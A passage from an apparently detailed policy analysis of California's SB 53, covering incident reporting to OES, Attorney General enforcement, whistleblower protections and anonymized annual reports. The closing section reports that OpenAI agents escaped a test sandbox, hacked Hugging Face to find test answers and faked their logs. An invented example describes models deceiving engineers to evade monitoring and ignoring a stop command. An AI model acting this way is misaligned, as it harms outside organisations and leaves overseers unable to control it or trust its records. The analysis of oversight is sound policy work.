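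All these requests were still undecided in March 2026. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review staff recommended holding them open, which postponed a decision. The figures are what Newsom requested, not necessarily what the Legislature approved.

### Deciding which reports matter most

OES has published little guidance on how to report. Its portal page reproduces the rule on when to send internal-use risk summaries and refers readers to the bill. The page does not mention the 15-day or 24-hour deadlines or give examples of incidents that qualify. SB 53 does not require OES to publish guidance, but without it two companies could reach different conclusions about whether to report the same kind of incident.

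In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and co-authors include triage, or sorting information about incidents by priority, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also recommend that the state ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents because, they argue, SB 53 exists to produce evidence for later policy.

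OES can act on the first recommendation without new legislation, because SB 53 doesn't prevent it from choosing which reports to handle first. It could, for example, give priority to reports where people are still in danger, where someone still has stolen weights, or where the same fault could affect other companies' models.

The four required items don't directly answer any of these questions, so an official would have to find the answers in a description that may be two sentences long or persuade the company to provide them. Good triage therefore depends on the second recommendation, which OES can't fully carry out alone. It can add questions to the form and publish examples of a useful report, but the Legislature would have to expand the definition of a critical safety incident and require companies to supply evidence.

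OES appears to have recruited someone who has studied the problem. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford, now works at the office. Companies are hiring from the same small group of experts. Cuéllar, who also helped write the Carnegie report and co-led the 2025 California Report, is now at Anthropic, which must file reports with OES.

By early December 2026, OES had not published a count of the incident reports it had received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the first annual report as due on January 1, 2027. Companies may still have filed reports. SB 53 does not require OES to publish a running total, and the Public Records Act exemption lets it refuse requests for the reports themselves.

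## How does the Attorney General learn of a violation and penalize it?

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The act allows OES to pass on what it receives to the Attorney General, but does not require OES or any other office to report a violation. The Attorney General otherwise depends on company employees, published documents, journalists, outside researchers and the office's own power to demand records.

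The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the announced grounds were older California laws, not SB 53.

### What the Attorney General can penalize

Section 22757.15, in AGORA's copy of the act, lists four kinds of violation. Different people are likely to notice each one.

| Violation by a large frontier developer | Who could notice it most easily |
|---|---|
| Not publishing or sending a required document | Anyone, if it belongs on a website; OES, if it is an internal-use risk summary |
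| Making a prohibited false or misleading statement | Employees, and outsiders able to test the claim |
| Not reporting a critical safety incident as required | Employees, victims and journalists |
| Not complying with its own framework | Employees, and outsiders if the company's documents conflict |

A document must be "compliant", so a company could face a penalty for a framework that leaves out one of the ten required subjects, even if it published the framework on time.

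The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to measure severity. California's Unfair Competition Law directs courts setting civil penalties to consider factors such as willfulness, the duration of the misconduct and the defendant's assets. A judge applying SB 53 would have no such list when deciding whether a deliberate lie that endangered nobody is more severe than an honest mistake that left a dangerous model unprotected.

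SB 53 also doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that failed to send four quarterly summaries would probably have committed four violations, with a maximum penalty of $4 million. The count is less clear if a company uses a model for 100 days without a safeguard it promised in its framework. The act has no daily penalty, which favors counting this as one violation.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers. The cost of a single penalty is therefore unlikely to deter such a company, although a public lawsuit could also damage its reputation.

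Section 22757.15 provides only for monetary penalties. To get a court order that makes a company change its behavior, the Attorney General has to rely on another law.

SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to sue. California's Code of Civil Procedure generally allows one year for a suit over a penalty owed to the people of the state, and that limit probably applies here. A company that hid a violation for more than a year might escape the penalty, unless a court found that the violation was continuing or that the year started later than the violation.

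### Developers that face no SB 53 penalty

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not cover them. Because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing company can be exempt too. For example, a company that earns $450 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would face no SB 53 penalty for hiding an incident in March 2027, because it would not become a large frontier developer until 2028.

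It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which companies the penalties cover. LawAI wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, though the number may have grown since then. In any lawsuit, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company passed both the computing and revenue thresholds, and the best evidence of its computing use is usually in its own records.

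SB 53 penalizes only large developers, but the Unfair Competition Law might partly fill that gap. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts often let a plaintiff use a violation of another statute as the unlawful practice. The Attorney General could therefore ask a court to order a smaller developer to report an incident, and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 appears to allow this because it preserves remedies under existing law. The outcome would be uncertain, since the developer could argue that the Legislature deliberately exempted smaller companies from penalties.

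Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but others can bring some lawsuits about AI safety. In November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups drew up a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order rather than penalties. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and they must show that they lost money or property.

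### Whether OES must refer a case

SB 53 does not require OES to refer a case to the Attorney General, even if a report shows that a company broke the law. Either office "may transmit" incident reports and reports from covered employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but it must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security.

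The act does not list the Attorney General as a recipient of reports from OES, probably because the bill still sent incident reports to the Attorney General when Wiener agreed to this provision in July 2025. OES can almost certainly share the reports anyway, because the Attorney General's Department of Justice would ordinarily count as an appropriate state agency when a report suggests a violation.

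It is less clear whether OES may share the summaries of risk from internal use. The sharing provision does not mention them, and another provision limits access to "personnel with a specific need to know". The act does not restrict that phrase to OES staff, so it could include a state lawyer investigating the company. But a cautious OES official could decide that the summaries have to stay in the office.

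Outsiders can't see when a company fails to send a required summary, so OES may be the only public body in a position to notice. To recognize the violation, OES would also have to know whether the company had chosen a different schedule and whether it had assessed any risks in the period the summary would have covered. The Attorney General would probably not learn of the violation unless OES or an employee mentioned it.

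Late incident reports are also hard to detect. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, but the law only requires the form to include the date of the incident. If an incident happened on May 1 and the report arrived on June 20, the company may have discovered the incident on June 10 and reported it on time, or discovered it on May 2 and reported it more than a month late. OES could add the date of discovery to the form without a change in the law.

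LawAI recommends that the two offices collaborate closely to understand new threats and assess possible violations. OES could agree to send the Attorney General a list of overdue summaries and every report that suggests a violation. SB 53 permits such an agreement for incident reports but doesn't require one, and a later OES director could end it.

### What employees can safely report, and to whom

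Employees can tell the Attorney General about violations that no document would reveal. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protects covered employees, whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5, an older law, protects employees in every industry who report violations of the law.

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees of frontier developers | All employees |
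| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | A violation of any law |
| Which outside authorities they may tell | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

Both laws also protect certain reports inside the company. Section 1107.1 does not name OES, but section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation to OES because it is a government agency. That protection may not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. For example, an engineer on the safety team who has reasonable cause to believe that a model could help someone kill hundreds of people may warn the Attorney General under section 1107.1. If the company hasn't broken any law, neither section clearly protects the engineer from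 being fired for sending the same warning to OES.

LawAI calls this arrangement "perhaps unusual", since companies must send their incident reports to OES. It also means each office may have only part of the information about the same event, and neither is required to compare what it has with the other.

Section 1107.1 protects warnings about dangers as well as reports of events, and an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Wiener correctly told the San Francisco Public Press that a report could come "before or after" the harm. The newsroom, which investigated the late amendments in December 2025, concluded that the protections apply only after harm has occurred or when an employee predicts a catastrophe. It also printed a table that wrongly shows SB 53 offering no protection before harm occurs.

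The critics have a stronger point about how serious a danger must be before SB 53 protects an employee who reports it. The danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, so a fear that an agent will injure ten factory workers would not qualify. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for the aviation, automotive and rail industries protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard.

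Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newsroom that AI companies had worried about insiders revealing trade secrets. He said the final version was an attempt to balance that concern with public safety. That concern may explain why the protections are narrow, but a confidential report to the Attorney General exposes far less than a disclosure to a journalist, and SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

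### How the wider definition of an incident matters

The Labor Code defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, so that it also covers smaller models and thefts of model weights that cause only property loss. The broader definition mainly affects who is a covered employee. LawAI points out that information security staff could qualify because they are responsible for preventing such thefts.

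Covering more employees doesn't protect reports of every incident in the definition. Suppose hackers steal the weights of a frontier developer's small model, costing the company $3 million. The security engineer who handles the theft is probably a covered employee, but the company doesn't have to report the theft to OES. Section 1107.1 protects the engineer for telling the Attorney General about it only if the engineer reasonably believes the information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53.

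The Labor Code's definition of "catastrophic risk" is also wider, because it covers all foundation models. Covered employees can therefore warn about a catastrophic risk from a frontier developer's smaller models, even though the company's duties under SB 53 concern its frontier models.

### The hotline and the remedies for retaliation

Covered employees can report possible violations through a whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already operates. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. California does not require OES to refer a company's written report of an injury.

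During the initial review of a hotline call, the Attorney General or the agency reviewing the call must keep the caller's identity confidential. LawAI's statement that outside reporting channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore too broad, at least for the hotline. The committee's description does not extend this confidentiality beyond the initial review.

Large developers must also provide an internal process for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and inform its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any the employee accuses. The company may then fix a problem before anyone outside hears about it. But these reports do not go to the Attorney General, and LawAI warns that companies could often work out who had complained, particularly if few employees have access to the information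 reported.

If a company fires a covered employee for making a protected report, the employee can sue. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired the employee anyway for a legitimate reason. A court can order a temporary remedy during the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

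The financial consequences for a company that retaliates against a whistleblower are uncertain. SB 53's $1 million penalty doesn't cover retaliation, and LawAI puts the state's penalty for it at no more than $10,000 per violation. LawAI expects that an employee could also win damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the statute for ambiguous remedies and a lack of compensatory and punitive damages. SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, which supports LawAI's view, but the uncertainty would still give an employee reason to hesitate before risking a well-paid job.

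### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

Published documents let outsiders find violations without help from employees or OES. The first prominent attempt came in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

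OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", the first time one of its models reached that level. At that level, its framework called for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in a safety report published with the model. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks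 autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

Whether OpenAI violated its framework depends first on what the framework meant. If a high cybersecurity rating was enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI violated the framework however little autonomy the model had. SB 53's good-faith exemption would not clearly help, because it covers false statements, not failures to follow a framework, though a reasonable misunderstanding might make the violation less severe. If the safeguards were required only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, as OpenAI interprets the framework, the Attorney General would need evidence from inside the company to show that the model had it.

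Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that SB 53 requires very little because companies choose their own safety plans and can change them. But the act requires a large developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company can't simply reinterpret a promise after breaking it, although vague wording makes this easier to try.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. If the one-year limit applies and the violation occurred on the release date, the deadline to sue will be in early February 2027. OES had no formal role in the dispute, because a failure to follow a framework is not by itself a critical safety incident.

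Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which makes it harder for outsiders to find violations. But they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General's office could therefore ask for the missing text years after publication.

### Investigative powers and staff

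SB 53 gives the Attorney General no new investigative powers, but the office already has broad ones. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, investigate possible violations of law, inspect records and issue subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) before filing a lawsuit. If a company refuses, the department can ask a court to order it to comply.

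The Attorney General can therefore demand the agent logs, internal tests and emails that OES can only request. But the Attorney General needs a reason to investigate, and the most useful warning may be in a report that OES has not shared.

Besides requesting eight positions for SB 53, the Department of Justice had begun building wider expertise. Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025). By February 2026, he was describing an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", The Star reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

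That program has plenty of other work. Bonta was investigating xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and had raised concerns about chatbots that have sexual conversations with young people or explain how to commit suicide. A large case also takes many people. The state's November complaint against OpenAI lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta, the same number of people the department requested for all its SB 53 duties.

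### The investigation and lawsuit against OpenAI

The Attorney General's largest AI safety case began with OpenAI's public disclosure that its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month he served a subpoena on the company (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). His office also said that the department was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reported that he was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too.

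On November 16, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Its title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, which lets the state act against conditions that endanger the public, but it does not cite SB 53. That law could still matter, because an unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another statute.

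The complaint shows that the Attorney General can learn much more by investigating than by waiting for reports. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control only if the event met one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident, for example by injuring someone.

However, a subpoena doesn't guarantee full answers. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the office, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

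The state's allegations that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards resemble SB 53 violations. To win an SB 53 penalty, the Attorney General would have to show that the policies were part of OpenAI's framework, or that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or the framework. The laws cited in the complaint don't require that proof, and they allow a court to order OpenAI to change its testing. Both are plausible reasons for Bonta to have chosen those laws, though he may have had others.

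Bonta also had influence over OpenAI that he lacks over most of its competitors, because California's Attorney General supervises charitable assets and OpenAI's structure includes a nonprofit foundation. In October 2025, after a year-and-a-half investigation, he announced concessions from the company when it reorganized, including a commitment to prioritize safety. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the concessions as the result of extensive negotiations.

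### Would aviation's reporting system work for AI?

The strongest argument for sending incident reports to OES is that companies may be more candid with an office that cannot punish them. The best-known example comes from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program in 1975 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report safety problems. The FAA also punishes violations, so it arranged for NASA to collect the reports as a neutral party.

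A pilot who accidentally flies at the wrong altitude can report the mistake to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details before sharing the report. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using the report in an enforcement case unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it will generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, provided that the violation was inadvertent and the pilot meets other conditions.

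SB 53 separates the offices but leaves out most of the protections that encourage pilots to report.

| | Aviation reports to NASA | SB 53 reports to OES |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, voluntarily | Companies, because they must |
| Typical subject | Mistakes and near misses | Injuries, catastrophes and dangerous deception |
| What the enforcement office may receive | Reports without identifying details | The full report, if OES chooses to share it |
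| Use in an enforcement case | Prohibited, except for accidents and crimes | No prohibition |
| Protection from penalties | Usually, for prompt reports of accidental violations | None |

Suppose an AI company promises a tested shutdown system in its framework, but the system fails and an agent injures a worker. A detailed report would help OES understand the failure, but it could also help the Attorney General prove that the company had not followed its framework. The Attorney General could see the report even though its exemption from public records requests would keep it from journalists. The company's lawyers might therefore recommend the shortest truthful description that meets the form's four requirements.

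Companies still have reasons to report incidents, because SB 53 does not penalize a company merely for having one, and a large developer that hides one risks a penalty of up to $1 million. These incentives make companies more likely to report but do little to encourage useful detail. The Attorney General could promise to treat full and prompt reporting as a sign that a violation was less severe, and OES could publish a policy on when it shares reports, but neither would be as reliable as a rule in the statute.

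Copying aviation's immunity would not fully solve the problem either, because the FAA's protection excludes accidents, and most critical safety incidents involve injury or worse. The National Transportation Safety Board is a closer comparison for those events. Airlines must notify it of accidents, and it investigates them without punishing anyone. It has its own investigators and can issue subpoenas, so it relies less on an airline's candor than OES does on an AI company's.

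Immunity like aviation's would be more useful for near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test environment but harms nobody. A company could then describe a failed safeguard without giving the Attorney General evidence for a penalty. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report most near misses, and it doesn't protect companies that report them voluntarily.

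## What will the annual anonymized reports show?

From 2027, OES must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on what covered employees have disclosed. Neither office had published a report by early December 2026. The OES report may contain little more than a few counts. The public can't request the underlying documents, so these reports may be the only regular official account it gets of how SB 53 is working.

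### What each report must contain

| | OES report | Attorney General's report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Critical safety incidents that OES has reviewed since its preceding report | Covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed since the preceding report |
| Form | Anonymized and aggregated | Anonymized and aggregated |
| Information to leave out | Anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits | The same, plus anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality |
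| Recipients | The Legislature and the Governor | The Legislature and the Governor |
| Legal basis | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.13(g) | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.14(d) |

AGORA's copy of SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", so OES could publish a table of incidents by kind, a few pages of general lessons, or perhaps just a total.

The exclusions are stricter than the rule for sharing a single incident report, which only requires OES to weigh such risks before sharing it. Legislators who want more detail than the annual report gives could therefore ask OES for individual incident reports, though OES could refuse.

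The news site CalMatters warned that legislators may not receive information that companies characterize as trade secrets. For the annual report, OES decides whether to omit such information. A company can object, but SB 53 does not let it overrule OES.

### When the first reports are due

Both provisions start with "Beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter". That could mean the first report is due on January 1, or that each office must produce one at some point in 2027.

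The wording elsewhere in SB 53 supports the looser reading. The Department of Technology must make its recommendations "on or before January 1, 2027", and the report on CalCompute has the same deadline. Lawyers usually assume that when a legislature uses different words in the same act, it means different things. But the drafting may have been less careful here. In its summary of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection combined the two phrases, writing "beginning On or before January 1, 2027" for the Department of Technology.

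The state's register of agency reports lists the OES report as due January 1. The entry is good evidence of when state officials expect the report, but it can't change the statute, so January 1 is better read as an expected date than a firm legal deadline. SB 53 sets no penalty for an office that misses it.

The first reports should cover everything the offices have reviewed since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, because there are no earlier reports. After that, which report includes an incident will depend on when OES reviewed it, not when it happened. Suppose a model injures someone on December 10, 2026, the company reports it on December 22, and OES reviews the report on January 12. If OES had issued its annual report on January 1, the incident would not appear until the next one, almost 13 months after the injury.

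### Will the public be able to read them?

The reports should be public, because both offices must send them to the Legislature under section 9795 of the Government Code. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*, a state agency must post such a report on its website and give a telephone number for ordering a printed copy. The Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal office, also keeps a public list of the reports agencies submit. The current text took effect on June 30, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 9795*, so these rules were in force when the Legislature passed SB 53.

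The Attorney General's provision refers to Section 9795 of the Government Code, but the OES provision refers only to "Section 9795", even in the codified version on Counsel Stack. The OES provision is in the Business and Professions Code, where a section number without a named code would ordinarily refer to that same code. The omission is almost certainly a drafting error and should make no difference, because Section 9795 of the Government Code applies to any report that a law requires a state agency to submit to the Legislature's members generally.

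Each legislator automatically receives a summary of no more than one page and must request the full report, so legislators may see less of the reports than the public does. OES's choice of what to include in the summary could therefore matter as much as the rest of the report.

### What falls outside the reports

Several kinds of information fall outside what the two offices have to report:

- reports from the public that OES chooses not to review;
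- the internal-use risk summaries that large developers send to OES, because they describe assessments of risk, not incidents;
- events that do not meet the definition of a critical safety incident, such as an agent's escape from a test environment that injures nobody;
- incidents that OES never hears about, including any that a company reports only to the police;
- concerns that employees raise only inside the company or with a federal authority;
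- complaints from contractors and from employees whose work does not involve critical safety incidents;
- investigations, lawsuits and penalties.

Another agency may review whistleblower hotline calls. If it does, the Attorney General could leave those calls out of the annual report on the ground that its own office had not reviewed them.

The text doesn't mention enforcement, but the Attorney General's report must contain information "about reports from covered employees", which could include how many of those reports led to an investigation. It still wouldn't cover cases that began with a news story or a company's own disclosure. Anyone who wants to know how often the state has sought SB 53 penalties will have to look in court records, which don't show investigations that ended without a lawsuit.

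### How three incidents can identify a company

Removing names protects a company only if readers can't work out which company it is, and that is hard to ensure in an industry with so few companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts believed only a few models exceeded SB 53's computing threshold, although Carnegie expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

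In this invented example, there are six frontier developers and OES reviews three incidents that happened in 2027:

- In February, Company B loses control of a model in a private laboratory and a technician is hurt. The news media never hear about it.
- In May, a model deceives Company C's engineers to get around their monitoring. That month the company announces that it has suspended internal use of a model, but gives no reason.
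- In August, Company A's model ignores a stop command while directing warehouse vehicles, and one of them breaks a worker's leg. Newspapers name the company.

OES then publishes this table:

| Kind of incident | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering with injury | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Realized catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control with injury | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
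| Deception of the developer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who remembers the warehouse accident will recognize Company A in the third quarter. The accident was already public, but readers will also learn from the table that OES counted it as a loss of control, which the company may have denied.

Company C has more to lose, because nobody outside the company knew why it had suspended its model. A journalist who sees one case of deception listed for the second quarter, and knows that one of only six developers suspended a model then, has good reason to suspect Company C. But the journalist could be wrong. If the deception happened at Company D, the table would damage Company C's reputation even though it suspended its model for some other reason.

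Adding more columns would make this worse. Suppose OES adds the average number of days between incident and report for each category. Only one incident involved deception, so that category's average would be Company C's own figure. If it were 41 days, readers would suspect that the company had missed the 15-day deadline, even though it might not have discovered the deception until a month after it happened.

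Companies' own announcements can help readers identify an anonymized incident. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website in May and August. Those events probably don't meet SB 53's definition. If they did, the months and the description would make them easy to find in a table like this one.

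### Would a health agency's privacy rule help?

California's health agencies have a standard procedure for publishing statistics about small groups of patients. The California Health and Human Services Agency's *Data De-Identification Guidelines* (2025) call for a closer look at any table with a figure derived from fewer than 11 people or from a population of fewer than 20,000. Agencies can usually publish zeros, because an event that didn't happen can't identify anyone. The Department of Health Care Services' *Data De-Identification Guidelines* (2025) adapt the procedure for that department.

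The threshold of 11 triggers a review, not an automatic ban. If the review finds a real risk, CalHHS's *4.4 Statistical Masking* suggests using fewer variables, merging categories or hiding the small figures. An agency that hides one figure generally has to hide another in the same row and another in the same column, because readers could otherwise recover the first by subtracting from the totals.

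SB 53 does not require OES to use this procedure. If OES used it to hide every count from 1 to 10, all three incidents would disappear from the table and only zeros would remain. The year's total of three would also be too small to publish. OES would need at least 176 incidents a year, 11 for each of the 16 cells, to publish a nonzero count in every cell.

Hiding the numbers would not protect Company A, because a hidden figure surrounded by zeros still shows that a loss of control occurred in the third quarter. OES would have to hide some of the zeros too, which would make the table almost useless.

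If OES counted companies instead of incidents, no figure could reach the threshold, because there are only six developers. The rule also fits companies poorly, because CalHHS wrote it to protect people with a legal right to privacy. The injured technician has that right, but SB 53 protects a company's trade secrets and cybersecurity, and it doesn't list embarrassment as a reason for leaving information out.

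Using fewer variables in each table would work better. OES could publish separate tables of incidents by kind and by quarter. Readers would learn that there were two losses of control and one deception, and that one incident happened in each of the first three quarters. They could still match the warehouse accident to its quarter, but they couldn't tell whether the deception happened in the first quarter or the second. That would weaken the link to Company C's announcement in May, and legislators would lose little information.

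The threshold makes more sense for the Attorney General, whose annual report concerns individuals. If the office disclosed that one report came from a security engineer worried about stolen model weights, the engineer's employer might know who had sent it. An annual report that gave only "fewer than 11" would be frustrating, but the duty to protect employees' confidentiality could justify it.

### What a legislator could learn

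A count of zero incidents in an OES report would be weak evidence of a safe year. It could mean that no model caused a qualifying incident, but it could also mean that companies failed to report, that OES had not finished its reviews, or that the definition missed the events that mattered. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

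The number of incidents in each category is more useful than the total. Even two or three cases of deception in a year would be an important warning, since they could come before any harm. OES could also report how many incidents involved internal use of a model, which it collects on its form. Neither figure would reveal a trade secret, but an account of how a model got around its developer's monitoring might. OES would then have to omit that account, even though legislators would need this kind of detail to decide which safeguards to require.

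Trends will take years to appear in the reports. If the danger never changed and incidents happened independently at an average rate of three a year, chance alone would produce five or more incidents in nearly one year out of five. A rise from three to five would therefore be very weak evidence that the danger had grown.

A new definition could cause a much larger rise. The definition envisioned in Newsom's September order would include loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). In November, the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If the Legislature adopts a wider definition, the annual count could rise from a handful to dozens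 without any change in how models behave. OES could prevent confusion by also publishing a count under the old definition.

OES will find it hard to show companies' delays unless it adds the date of discovery to its form, but it could publish how long its own reviews took. SB 53 doesn't require that figure, but publishing it would expose no company's secrets and would help the Legislature judge whether OES has enough staff. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the California Report, told CalMatters that SB 53's practical effect depends heavily on how the state implements and enforces it.

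### How much detail should OES publish?

Critics of SB 53 object that the public will not find out which models are dangerous. They also have reason to doubt that companies will disclose this voluntarily, since Bommasani's group found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly reported incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) complain in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after their models break out. Hoefer argues that AI harms would be easier to deal with if there were a shared factual record.

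GovAI wants independent investigations whose lessons improve safety across the industry. A table of incident counts can't provide those lessons, because an engineer at another company who reads that there were two losses of control doesn't learn how to prevent another.

The reasons for secrecy apply mainly to technical descriptions and much less to annual counts, particularly when the incidents are months old. The case for secrecy is strongest while a fault remains unfixed. The Legislature found in SB 53 that disclosing the underlying reports "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and business groups had warned that criminals and foreign adversaries would want the information companies send to OES.

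OES could meet some of the demand for detail by publishing lessons common to several incidents. For example, it could warn that in two cases the model could alter the software that carried the stop command. Engineers elsewhere could check their own systems for the same weakness without knowing which companies had reported it. OES would depend on those companies to explain the fault, and it would have to wait for them to fix it before publishing.

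## How did the arrangement cope with the AI incidents of 2026?

SB 53 played almost no part in California's response to the AI incidents of 2026. OES said the best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, fell below the reporting threshold, and the Attorney General investigated and sued under older laws. The main problem was the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers injuries and catastrophes. The 2026 incidents were break-ins with no known injuries, though one part of the definition may still have covered the OpenAI incident.

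### The incidents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. Within a week, OpenAI said that its models, including an unreleased one, were responsible. The company had been testing how well the models could hack when they left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* called the attack one of the first publicly disclosed cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own.

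The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Afterward, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine part of the incident. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported.

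The known consequences were limited. John Lindsay of OpenAI told legislators on August 10 that the company had found no evidence of access to its own customers' data, or of "broad" access to the data of Hugging Face's customers (CalMatters hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

At the same hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted her company to search about 141,000 of its test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. Guru said that the break-ins had not affected customer data and that Anthropic had stopped the testing and notified the organizations.

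Meta later disclosed that its AI systems had also entered outside systems without permission. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. In the complaint, the Attorney General also alleges attacks on foreign government databases that held health information and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

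| Kind of critical safety incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering with injury | No known injury | No known injury |
| Realized catastrophe | No known harm on that scale | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control with injury | Loss of control, but no known injury | No known injury |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable, because agents faked their logs | No sign of it in Anthropic's account |

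Only the fourth kind is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. Faking activity logs can easily count as deceiving the developer to undermine its monitoring.

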